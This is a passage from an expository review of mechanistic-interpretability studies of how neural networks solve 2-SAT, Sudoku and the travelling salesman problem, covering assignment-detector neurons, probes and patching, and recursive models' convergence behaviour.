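A network could more plausibly memorise the answers for formulas this small than for the 3-SAT formulas discussed earlier. Five variables allow 40 different clauses, and there are about 848 million ways to choose ten of them. But renaming variables and swapping true and false can turn one formula into as many as 3,840 equivalent ones, so there may be little more than 220,000 distinct cases. A network that recognised equivalent formulas could store whether each case is satisfiable.

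### From clauses to assignments

The first layer gathers a clause's two literals at the position of the second, which is the first position where both are available because attention only reaches back to earlier positions. In "(A or B)", the vector at B comes to represent the whole clause.

The second layer combines the clauses, and 34 neurons in its MLP respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables have 2^5 = 32 possible assignments, and each neuron responds to one or more of them. The output acts as a logical OR, so the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

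A neuron can test an assignment against a whole formula because an assignment makes exactly ten of the 40 possible clauses false, one for each pair of variables. The neuron could start out active and receive a strong negative input from each of those ten clauses that appears in the formula. It would then stay active only if the formula contained none of them, which means that the assignment satisfies the formula.

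Here is a formula with three variables, shorter than those in the experiment:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or C) and (not A or not B)

If TFT stands for A true, B false and C true, the four clauses rule out the following of the eight assignments.

| Clause | Assignments it makes impossible |
|---|---|
| A or B | FFT, FFF |
| not A or C | TTF, TFF |
| not B or C | TTF, FTF |
| not A or not B | TTT, TTF |

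The detectors for the two remaining assignments, TFT and FTT, stay active, so the OR gives "satisfiable". Adding the clause (A or not C) rules out FTT and leaves only the detector for TFT active. Adding (B or not C) as well switches that detector off, and the output becomes "unsatisfiable". The procedure tests all the assignments at once, without guessing a value or deriving anything from earlier conclusions.

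The network therefore works in nearly the same way as the imaginary network with eight detectors, the earlier example of a fixed-size procedure. It gets about one formula in 400 wrong even with five variables, but its neurons respond to a property that very different formulas can share, so it doesn't need to have memorized the answer for each formula.

### Four axioms for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues test this account by comparing the network with its explanation step by step. The network t consists of components t1, t2, ..., td, in that order, and the explanation h has a matching step for each. For the 2-SAT network, the steps are to parse the text into clauses, work out which neurons are active, and take the OR. A function αi translates the activations after component i into the terms of the explanation, for example into a set of clauses, and a function γi translates those terms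 back into activations. In the table, x is an input, t[1..i] is the first i components, t[i+1..d] is the rest, and z = t[1..i−1](x) stands for the activations just before component i.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation, run from the start, predicts the network's state after component i | αi(t[1..i](x)) = h[1..i](α0(x)) |
| Component equivalence | Step i, given the network's actual state before it, predicts the state after it | αi(ti(z)) = hi(αi−1(z)) |
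| Prefix replaceability | The explanation can replace the first i components without changing the output | t[i+1..d](γi(h[1..i](α0(x)))) = t(x) |
| Component replaceability | Step i can replace component i alone without changing the output | t[i+1..d](γi(hi(αi−1(z)))) = t(x) |

Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a randomly drawn formula, where ε is the permitted error rate. The reported error rates are upper 95 per cent confidence bounds, so the observed rates were slightly lower.

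The prefix axioms let errors accumulate, because if the explanation parses a clause wrongly, its later steps use the wrong clause. The component axioms start each step from what the network has computed, so they show which step is wrong. The two equivalence axioms only compare states, so like a probe, they can't show that later layers use the information. Replaceability can show this, because the rest of the network has to compute its answer from activations that contain only what the explanation supplies.

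Some of the error rates depend heavily on the researchers' choices. When the parse also has to record the order of the literals, its error rate is 84.9 per cent. The order doesn't matter for satisfiability, since "A or B" and "B or A" mean the same, but the result shows that an explanation can fail by being too detailed. The replacement tests also depend on the strength of the activations that γ supplies. Without amplification, the output differed from the original network's for 24.9 per cent of formulas in one test and 13.5 per cent in another. A failed replacement can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the researchers translated it into activations of the wrong size.

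The axioms aren't specific to satisfiability. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) also applies them to a well-known interpretability study.

### Right outputs from the wrong neurons

The researchers described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if at least one of them satisfies the formula. The more detailed description gives each neuron a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which assignments satisfy the formula.

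The simpler reading predicted the network's verdicts better than the decision trees did, but it was worse at predicting which neurons were active. It mispredicted the verdict for 0.29 per cent of formulas, compared with 1.28 per cent for the decision trees, and the active neurons for 30.9 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent.

The figure of 0.29 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because when a network is nearly always right, agreement with its outputs mostly reflects its accuracy. The lists in the simpler reading together contain all 32 assignments, so their OR is true exactly when a formula has a solution. The simpler reading therefore solves every formula of this size correctly, and it can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong. The network was wrong about 0.24 per cent of the test formulas, which is in line with the 0.29 per cent bound. Any other correct solver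 would agree with the network equally often, even one that never tests a complete assignment.

The decision trees, however, have no neuron for two of the assignments, TFTFF and TTTFT. If no other assignment satisfies a formula, the trees predict that the network will classify it as unsatisfiable. Such formulas probably account for some of the 1.28 per cent.

An explanation can often be wrong about the neurons and still predict the verdict because the verdict is an OR of the neurons. When a formula has several solutions, several neurons tend to be active, and a mistake about one of them doesn't change the verdict. The test of the internal state is also strict, since a mismatch in any of the 34 neurons counts as a failure for the whole formula. If the mistakes were independent, failure rates of 30.9 and 18.2 per cent for whole formulas would correspond to error rates of about 1.1 and 0.6 per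 cent for each neuron.

The decision trees better describe what happens inside the network, although they predict its answers less well. They are also more flexible, so some of their advantage may come from describing peculiarities of single neurons instead of the method as a whole. In both readings, the neurons respond to whether particular complete assignments satisfy the formula, which makes enumeration much more credible than the match in outputs alone would.

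Other transformers trained on 2-SAT might learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks trained on the same modular addition task (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learned different algorithms after small changes to their settings or initial weights. Some ran several algorithms in parallel. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks were trained to track whether a binary sequence has an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, although this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the networks used different algorithms.

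### The implication graph

The standard textbook method for 2-SAT, from *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan, 1979), builds an implication graph instead of trying complete assignments. Each clause gives two implications. For example, (A or B) means that if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. The graph has a point for each variable and each negated variable, and an arrow for each implication.

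Two points belong to the same strongly connected component if arrows lead from the first to the second and back. They must then have the same truth value. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable is in the same component as its negation, and an algorithm can find all the components in time proportional to the size of the graph.

In the example with all six clauses, the arrows include

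C → A → not B → not C

and

not C → not A → B → C

If C is true, it must be false, and if C is false, it must be true, so the formula has no solution. Without the last two clauses, only the second chain remains, so C must be true and the formula has the two solutions found above.

The graph method and enumeration compute different intermediate values. A network that used the graph method would need to represent which literals imply which others, including implications that follow only through a chain of clauses. The 34 neurons instead respond to complete assignments.

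The network may have been deep enough for the graph method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points of a graph are connected as long as no shortest path is longer than 3^L steps. For two layers, the limit is nine steps, and an implication graph for five variables has ten points, so none of its shortest paths can exceed that. However, the theorem is about graphs whose connections have no direction, and it assumes the transformer is given the complete table of connections. The 2-SAT network first has to assemble the clauses from text, which takes up one of its two layers.

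The training data may matter as much as the depth. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains. Their analysis of the simplified transformer shows that this happens because training graphs with paths too long for the model push it towards a heuristic of predicting that two points are connected if both have many connections. When the researchers removed such graphs from the training data, both the standard and simplified transformers learned the exact algorithm. For 2-SAT with five variables, enumeration is also exact, so training may not have favoured the graph method over it.

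### Why it stops at five variables

A sixth variable would double the number of assignments to 64, and the trained network has no detectors that take that variable into account. Some neurons may cover several assignments at once, but such a neuron has to detect whether any of them satisfies the formula, which is itself a small satisfiability problem. Combining assignments therefore isn't a general way to avoid the growth in the number of detectors.

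The graph method would have a size limit too. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) shows that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve 2-SAT at every size unless L = NL. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. NL is the same class for a machine that may also guess, and most researchers believe it is larger. A program can run a fixed number of layers within L's memory limit by recomputing each activation when needed instead of storing it. 2-SAT is among the hardest problems in NL, so solving it at every size within that limit would imply L = NL. Peng and colleagues stress that their result, too, is asymptotic and rests on an unproven conjecture.

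Any 2-SAT method that runs in one forward pass is therefore likely to be a fixed-size procedure, but how much the network must grow to raise the limit can differ enormously between methods. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can decide whether one point is reachable from another in any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, so two more layers double the maximum number of points. Solving 2-SAT involves checking reachability between each variable and its negation, but a network can run these checks in parallel. The last column of the table applies the formula to a single check.

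| Variables | Assignments to test | Points in the implication graph | Layers for reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 29 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 31 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 100 | 34 |

With five variables, enumeration clearly takes fewer resources. With 50, no network could have enough neurons for it, while the graph method would need only seven more layers than with five. The proof guarantees that these layer counts are enough, but a trained network might need fewer.

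A network that only has to check one assignment can handle expressions of any size. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) presents a 280-parameter transformer that provably evaluates Boolean expressions of any depth, given the variables' values. The model can also learn to do this perfectly from random weights when trained on expressions of depth one or two. This is a general algorithm in the strict sense, but it does the job of a single detector, so deciding satisfiability still requires a way to choose which assignments to check.

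The detectors would work just as well for 3-SAT. Five variables allow 80 three-literal clauses, and each assignment again makes exactly ten of them false. The first layer or layers would have to gather three literals instead of two, but the rest of the procedure could stay the same. The network's method doesn't use the properties that make 2-SAT easy, and it would also solve 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, if the formulas were small enough. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) likewise notes that transformers may solve satisfiability easily when the input is small.

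For larger formulas, a deeper network could solve 2-SAT by using the implication graph instead of testing every assignment, but nobody knows a comparably efficient method for 3-SAT. A million detectors could cover every assignment of at most 19 variables. With 400 variables, there are about 2.6 × 10^120 assignments, far too many to test. Backtracking search needs far fewer steps, but it doesn't suit a fixed number of layers. So if a language model gave correct verdicts on 3-SAT formulas with hundreds of variables in a single forward pass, it would most likely be using a learned heuristic.

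## Sudoku: forced moves, guesses and repeated correction

The 2-SAT network of Palumbo and colleagues could test every assignment at once because there were only 32. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and about 2 × 10^77 possible fillings, so a network that solves Sudoku needs another method. Transformers trained on a solver's moves write the digits one at a time, while small recursive networks repeatedly revise a hidden draft of the whole grid.

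In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 by 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The puzzle supplies some digits as clues, and a proper puzzle has only one solution. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) notes that the generalised game, on grids of any size, is NP-complete. The 9 by 9 game is finite, so it cannot be NP-hard, but individual puzzles still vary greatly in difficulty. *The Chaos Within Sudoku* (2012) studied these differences by translating 9 by 9 puzzles into satisfiability problems. A natural translation has 729 variables, one for each statement of the form "this cell contains this digit".

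### Candidates, forced moves and guesses

The candidates of an empty cell are the digits that don't yet appear in its row, column or box. Suppose a row still lacks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its four empty cells are W, X, Y and Z. Other digits in their columns and boxes leave these candidates:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| After placing 1 in W | – | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
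| After guessing 2 in X | – | – | 4 | 4 |

W has only one candidate, which makes it a naked single. Once W is filled with 1, each of the other cells has two candidates. A solver that uses only the naked-single rule now has to guess. If it tries 2 in X, both Y and Z have to be 4, which the rules forbid, so it undoes the guess and puts 3 in X.

A better solver would not have needed to guess. In the second line of the table, 3 is a candidate only in X, so it must go there even though 2 would also fit there. Solvers call this a hidden single. On harder puzzles, naked and hidden singles run out, and the solver has to use more elaborate rules or guess.

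In satisfiability terms, both kinds of forced move are unit propagation, in which a clause has only one literal left that could be true, so that literal must be true. For a naked single, the clause is "W contains 1 or 2 or ... or 9". For a hidden single, it is "3 is in the first cell of this row, or the second, or ... or the ninth". A solver that makes forced moves, guesses when it has none and undoes failed guesses is therefore a form of DPLL.

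### Rows, columns and boxes inside a transformer

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each training text gave the clues, then the moves of a conventional solver that used naked singles, hidden singles and backtracking. The vocabulary had one token for each of the 729 possible placements, plus markers for opening a guess, abandoning a failed branch and declaring the puzzle solved. On 150,000 new puzzles, the network got 98.4 per cent of the cells right and completed 97.5 per cent of the grids.

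Like the small models that Pan and colleagues trained on written 3-SAT searches, this network has its earlier moves in its input, so each forward pass only has to find the next one. It still has to work out the state of the board, because the text lists only placements, not candidates or the digits missing from a row. The researchers looked for this information with linear probes on the residual stream at the token that ends the clues.

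| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | Never much above 80 per cent |
| Whether a digit is a candidate in a cell | 729 | Perfect in layers 4 to 6, lower at the end |
| Whether a digit is present in a row, column or box | 243 | Perfect in the middle layers, no drop at the end |

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the network organises the board by rows, columns and boxes rather than cell by cell, as a human analyst would expect. The low score for cell contents fits this view. Suppose the network represents only that a certain row, column and box each contain a 7. The cell where they meet may hold that 7, or the 7s may be in other cells, so a probe can't reliably determine the cell's contents from this information. The same kind of information is enough to identify candidates, since 7 is a candidate in an empty cell exactly when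 it is absent from the cell's row, column and box.

The candidate probes' perfect accuracy complicates the conclusion, because it shows that information about single cells is also easy to read. To test whether this information comes from the rows, columns and boxes, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the directions that the probes had learned for the same digit in different cells. The direction for "7 is a candidate here" might be the negative sum of the directions for "7 is in the row", "7 is in the column" and "7 is in the box". If so, and if these three are equally long and at right angles, the candidate directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share only a row, 2/3 when they share a row and a box, and 0 when they are unrelated. The measured averages in layer 6 were about 0.33, 0.65 and 0. This close match is better evidence for the proposed structure than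 the probe accuracies are.

The researchers then used patching to test whether the network relies on these directions. They took 300 boards and the next placement on each, for example 9 in row 3, column 5. In the activations before the move, they replaced the components along three probe directions with their values from after the move, so that the activations represented 9 as already present in the row, the column and the box. Patching at layer 4 lowered the placement's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and the network chose a different move in more than 99 per cent of cases. About three quarters of the new choices were legal on the original board, so the patch had not merely disrupted the network.

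The size of the drop calls for caution because the same patch lowered the logit by 9 to 15 in the earliest layers, before the stable representation appears. Probes trained on those layers fail on the later ones. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that their causal evidence for these directions comes from a single patching protocol. Patches of the same size along random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to rows, columns and boxes.

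The attention heads provide separate evidence. Several heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box or to a group of three rows or columns. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of absent digits. The researchers replaced the output of each of three such heads with its average and measured the logits of illegal placements. Within the head's area, these rose by 1.43 for the head covering columns 4 to 6, by 1.69 for the head covering rows 7 to 9, and by 0.94 for the head covering the central box. In similar regions outside each head's area, they fell by 0.1 to 0.2. Each head therefore helps to enforce the rules in its own part of the grid.

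### Neurons that choose the next cell

In the residual stream entering the last MLP, the correct digit for a naked single already has the highest logit of the nine digits for that cell in 98.77 per cent of cases. But a board can have several naked singles, and the network can fill only one at a time.

The last MLP contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has become a naked single. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell almost equally and hardly affects any other cell. This is enough because the correct digit already has the highest logit in the cell and stays ahead when all nine rise together.

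To test these neurons, the researchers collected 1,000 boards with exactly two naked singles and replaced the relevant neuron's activation with its average. The logit of the placement the network had been about to make fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66. The network could still fill the other cell, so the ablation had removed one move without disrupting the rest of the procedure.

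This part of the network has a fixed size, like the 2-SAT network with its detectors for complete assignments. A 16 by 16 grid would need detectors for 256 cells and a vocabulary of 4,096 placements. These requirements still grow far more slowly than those of the 2-SAT network, because the Sudoku detectors only have to recognise the next forced move, and the written text records the moves so far.

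### Reading candidates from the output

Shah and colleagues had already found, from behaviour alone, that choosing a cell and choosing a digit are separate difficulties. Their transformer also had eight layers, but it wrote each move as three tokens, for the row, column and digit. It learned from a solver that uses seven strategies common among human players. The researchers left out every puzzle this solver could not finish, so the network never had to learn backtracking.

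It solved 87.2 per cent of new puzzles and got 94.2 per cent of the cells right. When the solver chose each cell to fill, the network entered the right digit 99.0 per cent of the time. Most of its errors therefore came from choosing a cell before there was enough information to fill it. The order of the training moves also had a large effect. The same kind of network solved only 7.2 per cent of puzzles when the training texts listed the cells from top left to bottom right, and about 1 per cent when they listed them in random order.

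Shah and colleagues also tested whether the network had information about candidates. They gave it a board and the position of an empty cell, then took its highest-logit digits, as many as the solver had candidates left for that cell. On average, 93 per cent of these digits matched the solver's candidates when 35 cells were full, and 99 per cent when 75 were. The test covered all the empty cells, including those the network would not have chosen to fill next, but only on puzzles it solved correctly.

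This method has the advantage of using no trained probe, which might learn to work out the candidates itself. But the researchers supplied the number of candidates, and high logits for several digits need not come from a stored list. A network that can't determine which of three digits is correct will give all three a high logit because this improves its predictions. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes provide stronger evidence for an internal record of candidates, since they recover the candidates of every cell from a single position, before any question about a particular cell.

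The format of the moves may influence what a network learns. Shah and colleagues found that their network overlooked easy cells more often when the box determined the digit than when the row or column did. Their tokens give the row and column, but the network has to infer the box. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network receives each placement as a single token and has to learn from the data which row, column and box it belongs to. Probes of that network were perfect for boxes as well as for rows and columns.

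### How much the network copies from the solver

The training data makes the naked-single neurons less surprising. Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver wrote down every available naked single before looking for a hidden one, and it put simultaneous naked singles in random order. To predict such text well, a network has to identify all the naked singles and divide its probability among them, which is what the 91 neurons do. They show how the network applies the rule, but the preference for naked singles may come entirely from the solver.

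One test would be to train the same transformer on a solver that looks for hidden singles first. If the last MLP then contained detectors for "this row has only one place left for 3", that would show that the order came from the data. If naked-single neurons appeared anyway, they might be a natural way for a transformer to solve Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not run this test, and they say that models trained without backtracking remain an open case.

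The representation of rows, columns and boxes shows more about what the network learned beyond the solver's visible moves, because the solver never wrote that information down. Training rewarded only correct next-token predictions. Tracking which digits are present helps with those predictions, but the network had to learn its own method for doing it.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also don't explain how the network picks the cell for a guess, or how it recognises a contradiction. When the solver had to guess, it picked a random cell from those with the fewest candidates and tried the digits in random order. The network could learn to compare the numbers of candidates, but the solver's first choice of digit doesn't indicate which one is right.

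They also don't explain how the model restores the board after a failed guess. The abandoned placements remain in the text, so attention heads that suppress digits already present would have to ignore them. The probes for rows, columns and boxes kept separating present from absent digits throughout the traces, but the researchers grouped these results by the number of empty cells, which doesn't isolate the boards that follow a failed guess.

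These missing steps matter most for NP-hard problems, because making forced moves alone takes only polynomial time. Without a separate figure for puzzles that require guesses, we can't judge from the 97.5 per cent score how the network handles those steps. We therefore have good evidence that the network performs one part of a backtracking solver's work, but little about how it performs the rest.

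### Recursive networks and the puzzle with one empty cell

Hierarchical reasoning models and tiny recursive models are not language models, but they are a useful comparison because they work through the same puzzle many times without writing out any steps. They output all 81 digits at once. Their training data consist of puzzles and solutions, so unlike the transformers above, they have no solver's order of moves to copy.

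Both types apply the same small network F again and again:

z(t+1) = F(z(t), x)

Here x is the puzzle and z(t) is the hidden state after t steps. An output layer can turn the hidden state into a complete grid at any step. The hierarchical model has about 27 million parameters and splits its state into a part that changes slowly and a part that changes quickly. The tiny recursive model has about 7 million parameters and splits its state in a similar way. Both normally run for 16 steps.

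*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studies a hierarchical model that solved 55.0 per cent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu gave the model grids with only one row or one cell missing, it kept a correct solution only about 75 per cent of the time. Sometimes it got a puzzle with one empty cell wrong at every step. The design doesn't force the model to preserve the clues, so it can overwrite digits that were right.

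A network that could apply the naked-single rule to any board would not fail here, so this model had not learned a general algorithm. The failure is weaker evidence that the model guesses, because all its training puzzles were very hard and nearly complete boards were unfamiliar to it. When Ren and Liu added a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in, the model stopped failing on easy grids, but its accuracy on the hard puzzles rose only to 59.9 per cent.

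Their case for guessing depends more on how the model approaches hard puzzles. Its error falls smoothly from step to step when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single puzzle it often drops a little, stays flat for many steps and then suddenly falls to zero. On other puzzles, the hidden state settles at a false fixed point, where further updates hardly change it even though the grid is wrong.

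Ren and Liu measured how wrong such grids are by counting the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box. A row with three 4s, for example, adds two to the count, and only a legal grid has a count of zero. In the case they examined, the false fixed point was at a shallow local minimum of this count. On the direct path to the true solution, the count rose slightly before falling to zero, so a process that accepted only immediate improvements would remain stuck.

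Swapping all the 3s and 5s in a puzzle doesn't change its logic, but it does change the hierarchical model's input. In another experiment, the researchers ran the model on nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and took a vote among the runs that halted, which raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Accuracy reached 96.9 per cent when they also used the simplified training puzzles and took votes across ten training checkpoints. They conclude that the model guesses, meaning that it accepts the first fixed point it reaches, and that more attempts give it more chances to reach the right one.

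The benefit of relabelling suggests that success depends on more than the logic of the puzzle. But a backtracking solver with a strict time limit could show the same pattern. If it always tries small digits first, relabelling changes the order of its guesses, so it may finish one version in time but not another. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the model has made a wrong guess or needs more time.

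### Running for 512 steps

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran tiny recursive models for 512 steps instead of 16, without further training. They used 1,000 puzzles from a list of the hardest known to an online forum of Sudoku players.

| Model | Solved within 16 steps | Solved within 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 59.2 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
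| With an MLP in place of attention | 74.4 per cent | 91.9 per cent |

The attention model had not solved 408 of the puzzles after 16 steps, but it solved 283 of them in later steps. Half of these late solutions came by step 62. A second attention model, trained separately, also improved, from 52.1 to 72.6 per cent, so the gain is not limited to one set of weights, though its size varies.

The scores count a puzzle as solved if the correct grid appears at any step, so a model that kept changing its answer could get credit for a puzzle by reaching the solution only once. But 859 of the attention model's 875 solved puzzles stayed solved from then on, and the other 16 were correct again by step 512. After a solution, the hidden state also changed far less from one step to the next and nearly settled, even though the model receives no signal that its grid is correct.

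The updates must use information about the puzzle, because blind guessing couldn't reach the solution so quickly. With 50 empty cells and only two candidates in each, there would be about 10^15 possible grids, so 496 extra attempts would make practically no difference.

On puzzles that took more than 16 steps, the attention model progressed suddenly, as Ren and Liu's model had. For 99.3 per cent of these puzzles, the step that produced the solution changed the slow part of the model's hidden state more than any earlier step had. On puzzles that remained unsolved after 512 steps, the tiny model's state typically kept changing strongly, whereas Ren and Liu had found failures in which the hierarchical model settled on a wrong grid. Krishna and colleagues point out that some of these unsolved runs might eventually succeed if given more steps.

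The researchers also combined one attention model's output after 16 steps with a conventional backtracking search, which could try only the model's highest-scoring digits in each blank cell. With one, two or three digits per cell, the search solved hardly any additional puzzles, but with four it solved another 22.3 per cent of all the puzzles. Even when the model's grid was wrong, therefore, its scores still contained useful information about the right digits. But the conventional program did the backtracking, so this improvement doesn't show that the model can backtrack.

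### Search, guessing or convergence

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe the hierarchical model's method as constraint-aware iterative refinement, which sounds more gradual than the guessing in Ren and Liu's account. They found that the average number of wrong cells falls steadily over the 16 steps. When they stopped updating the slow part of the state after the first step, cell accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, so the later updates contribute to accuracy. These results are compatible with Ren and Liu's observations of single puzzles, because an average can fall steadily even if every puzzle improves in a sudden jump, provided the jumps come at different steps.

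The evidence that the updates use the rules of Sudoku is mixed. Probes detected with about 88 per cent accuracy whether a cell violated a row, column or box rule. But Rodrigues and Kang reported that removing the directions found by the probes had no more effect than removing random ones. Sparse autoencoders didn't isolate a small set of important features either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random ones. The model may spread the information over so many directions that no small group is essential.

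In Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer, by contrast, patching along three directions was enough to redirect the next move. Part of the difference may come from how the experiments were designed. Rodrigues and Kang deleted information, which a network might recover from elsewhere, while Kniazev and Fijalkow inserted a specific false fact about the board.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, disturbed the hidden state at one cell and measured where the activations changed, which doesn't require finding a meaningful direction. In the slow part of the hierarchical model, 37 per cent of the change fell within the same 3 by 3 box, compared with 19 per cent in the tiny recursive model and 11 per cent for an even spread over the grid. Both models therefore pass information preferentially between cells that share a box. We would expect this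 if they use the box rule, but it doesn't show how they decide which digit to change.

In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) help explain why the models often stay near a wrong grid before they find the solution. They ran several types of looped network from many different starting states. Slow runs lingered near saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and push it away in others, so a run eventually leaves. In the Sudoku network they examined, a related design called an Equilibrium Reasoner, these points corresponded to nearly correct grids with repeated digits.

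Lai and colleagues also followed a small looped transformer as it learned to solve systems of equations. Early in training, the wrong solutions were stable fixed points, and the network settled at whichever was nearest. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong solutions became saddle points, and the network began to reach correct ones. If Sudoku models change in the same way, the trapped runs that Ren and Liu observed and the slow runs that Krishna and colleagues observed may differ mainly in whether the wrong grids are still stable. This is a conjecture, because Lai and colleagues did not follow the training of a hierarchical or tiny recursive model on Sudoku.

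The equations also had something like forced moves, since some variables could be found by direct substitution. Others required several steps of elimination, and small differences in the starting state grew only along those variables. So the delays came from the part of the problem that was left after the easy deductions.

The recursive networks in these studies hold a complete grid, usually with errors, and keep changing it. None of the studies identifies the parts of a backtracking search in them, such as a record of guesses or a return to the exact board before a mistake. The closest conventional method is WalkSAT, the randomised solver that repairs a complete assignment. Such a local search can get stuck when every small change adds conflicts. Restarts and longer runs help but do not guarantee success.

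Unlike WalkSAT, which makes random choices and changes one variable at a time, the recursive networks follow a fixed update rule and can rewrite many cells in one step. Ren and Liu also consider it premature to claim that their model minimises the number of conflicts. Still, "guided local search" fits the sudden solutions and the benefit of extra steps better than blind guessing or steady progress towards the answer. If that description is right, the networks' method is a learned heuristic.

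The puzzles that are hard for a network of this kind need not be the ones that are hard for other solvers. *The Chaos Within Sudoku* reports that, in a continuous solver designed by hand, the typical length of the chaotic phase before a solution correlates well with human difficulty ratings. Krishna and colleagues found no such link between difficulty ratings and their attention model's failures. The 125 puzzles it never solved had a slightly lower median rating than the others. All 1,000 puzzles came from a list of extremely hard ones, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but the ratings at least don't explain why the model failed on those 125.

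## The travelling salesman and graph colouring: learned heuristics

In the travelling salesman problem, the solver receives a list of cities and the distance between each pair, and has to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Any ordering of the cities is a valid tour, so the only difficulty is making it short. An answer can therefore be nearly right, unlike a finished Sudoku grid.

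### A short tour and a proof that no tour is shorter

With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours, because neither the starting city nor the direction changes the length. Five cities have 12 tours, and 100 cities have about 4.7 × 10^155. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. In *The Transformer Network for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Bresson and Laurent (2021) distinguish exact algorithms, which guarantee the shortest tour but become too slow as the number of cities grows, from heuristics, which run faster without that guarantee.

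A heuristic may find the shortest tour without proving that it is the shortest. The following distances are for five of the six cities in a prompt that Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) gave to language models in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| B | – | 32 | 38 | 42 |
| C | – | – | 46 | 31 |
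| D | – | – | – | 26 |

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the salesman always goes to the closest city he has not yet visited. From A, he visits C, E, D and B and returns to A, for a total distance of 27 + 31 + 26 + 38 + 36 = 158. The shortest tour is A, C, B, D, E, A, which has length 27 + 32 + 38 + 26 + 29 = 152. At C, he goes to E because it is one unit closer than B, but this leaves the remote city B until last and makes the tour six units longer than the shortest one.

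If the salesman starts at D instead, the same rule produces the shortest tour, but following the rule doesn't reveal that this run succeeded and the earlier one failed. We could prove that 152 is the minimum by measuring the other 11 tours, but 100 cities have far too many tours to measure. Exact solvers instead use lower bounds to rule out many tours at once. Every tour uses two roads at each city, and the two shortest roads at each of the five cities add up to 290. Since this sum counts each road of a tour twice, no tour can be shorter than 145. The bound proves that the tour of 152 is at most 5 per cent too long, but not that it is the shortest.

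Researchers score solvers by the optimality gap, the percentage by which a tour exceeds the shortest one. For the tour of 158, the gap is 3.9 per cent. In a comparison on random 100-city maps, Bresson and Laurent report an average gap of 0.00 per cent for LKH-3, a heuristic program designed by hand, and 1.42 per cent for their own transformer when it builds a single tour. Neither program proves how close its tours are to the shortest, so researchers calculate the gaps using the shortest tours found by Concorde, an exact solver.

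### Features in a 100-city solver

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, studied the internals of a transformer that builds tours of 100 cities placed at random in a square. Its input is a list of coordinates, so it is not a language model. An encoder turns the coordinates into one vector per city, and a decoder then picks cities one at a time until the tour is complete. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for shorter tours and needed no solved examples. Its tours came within about 1 per cent of the optimal length.

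To extract features, the researchers ran the solver on 100,000 maps, recorded the vectors in the encoder's final residual stream, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. The autoencoder had four times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, and for each city it kept only the largest tenth of the activations. The researchers chose these settings from 24 combinations, partly by judging how interpretable the features looked, so the selection favoured features that people can describe.

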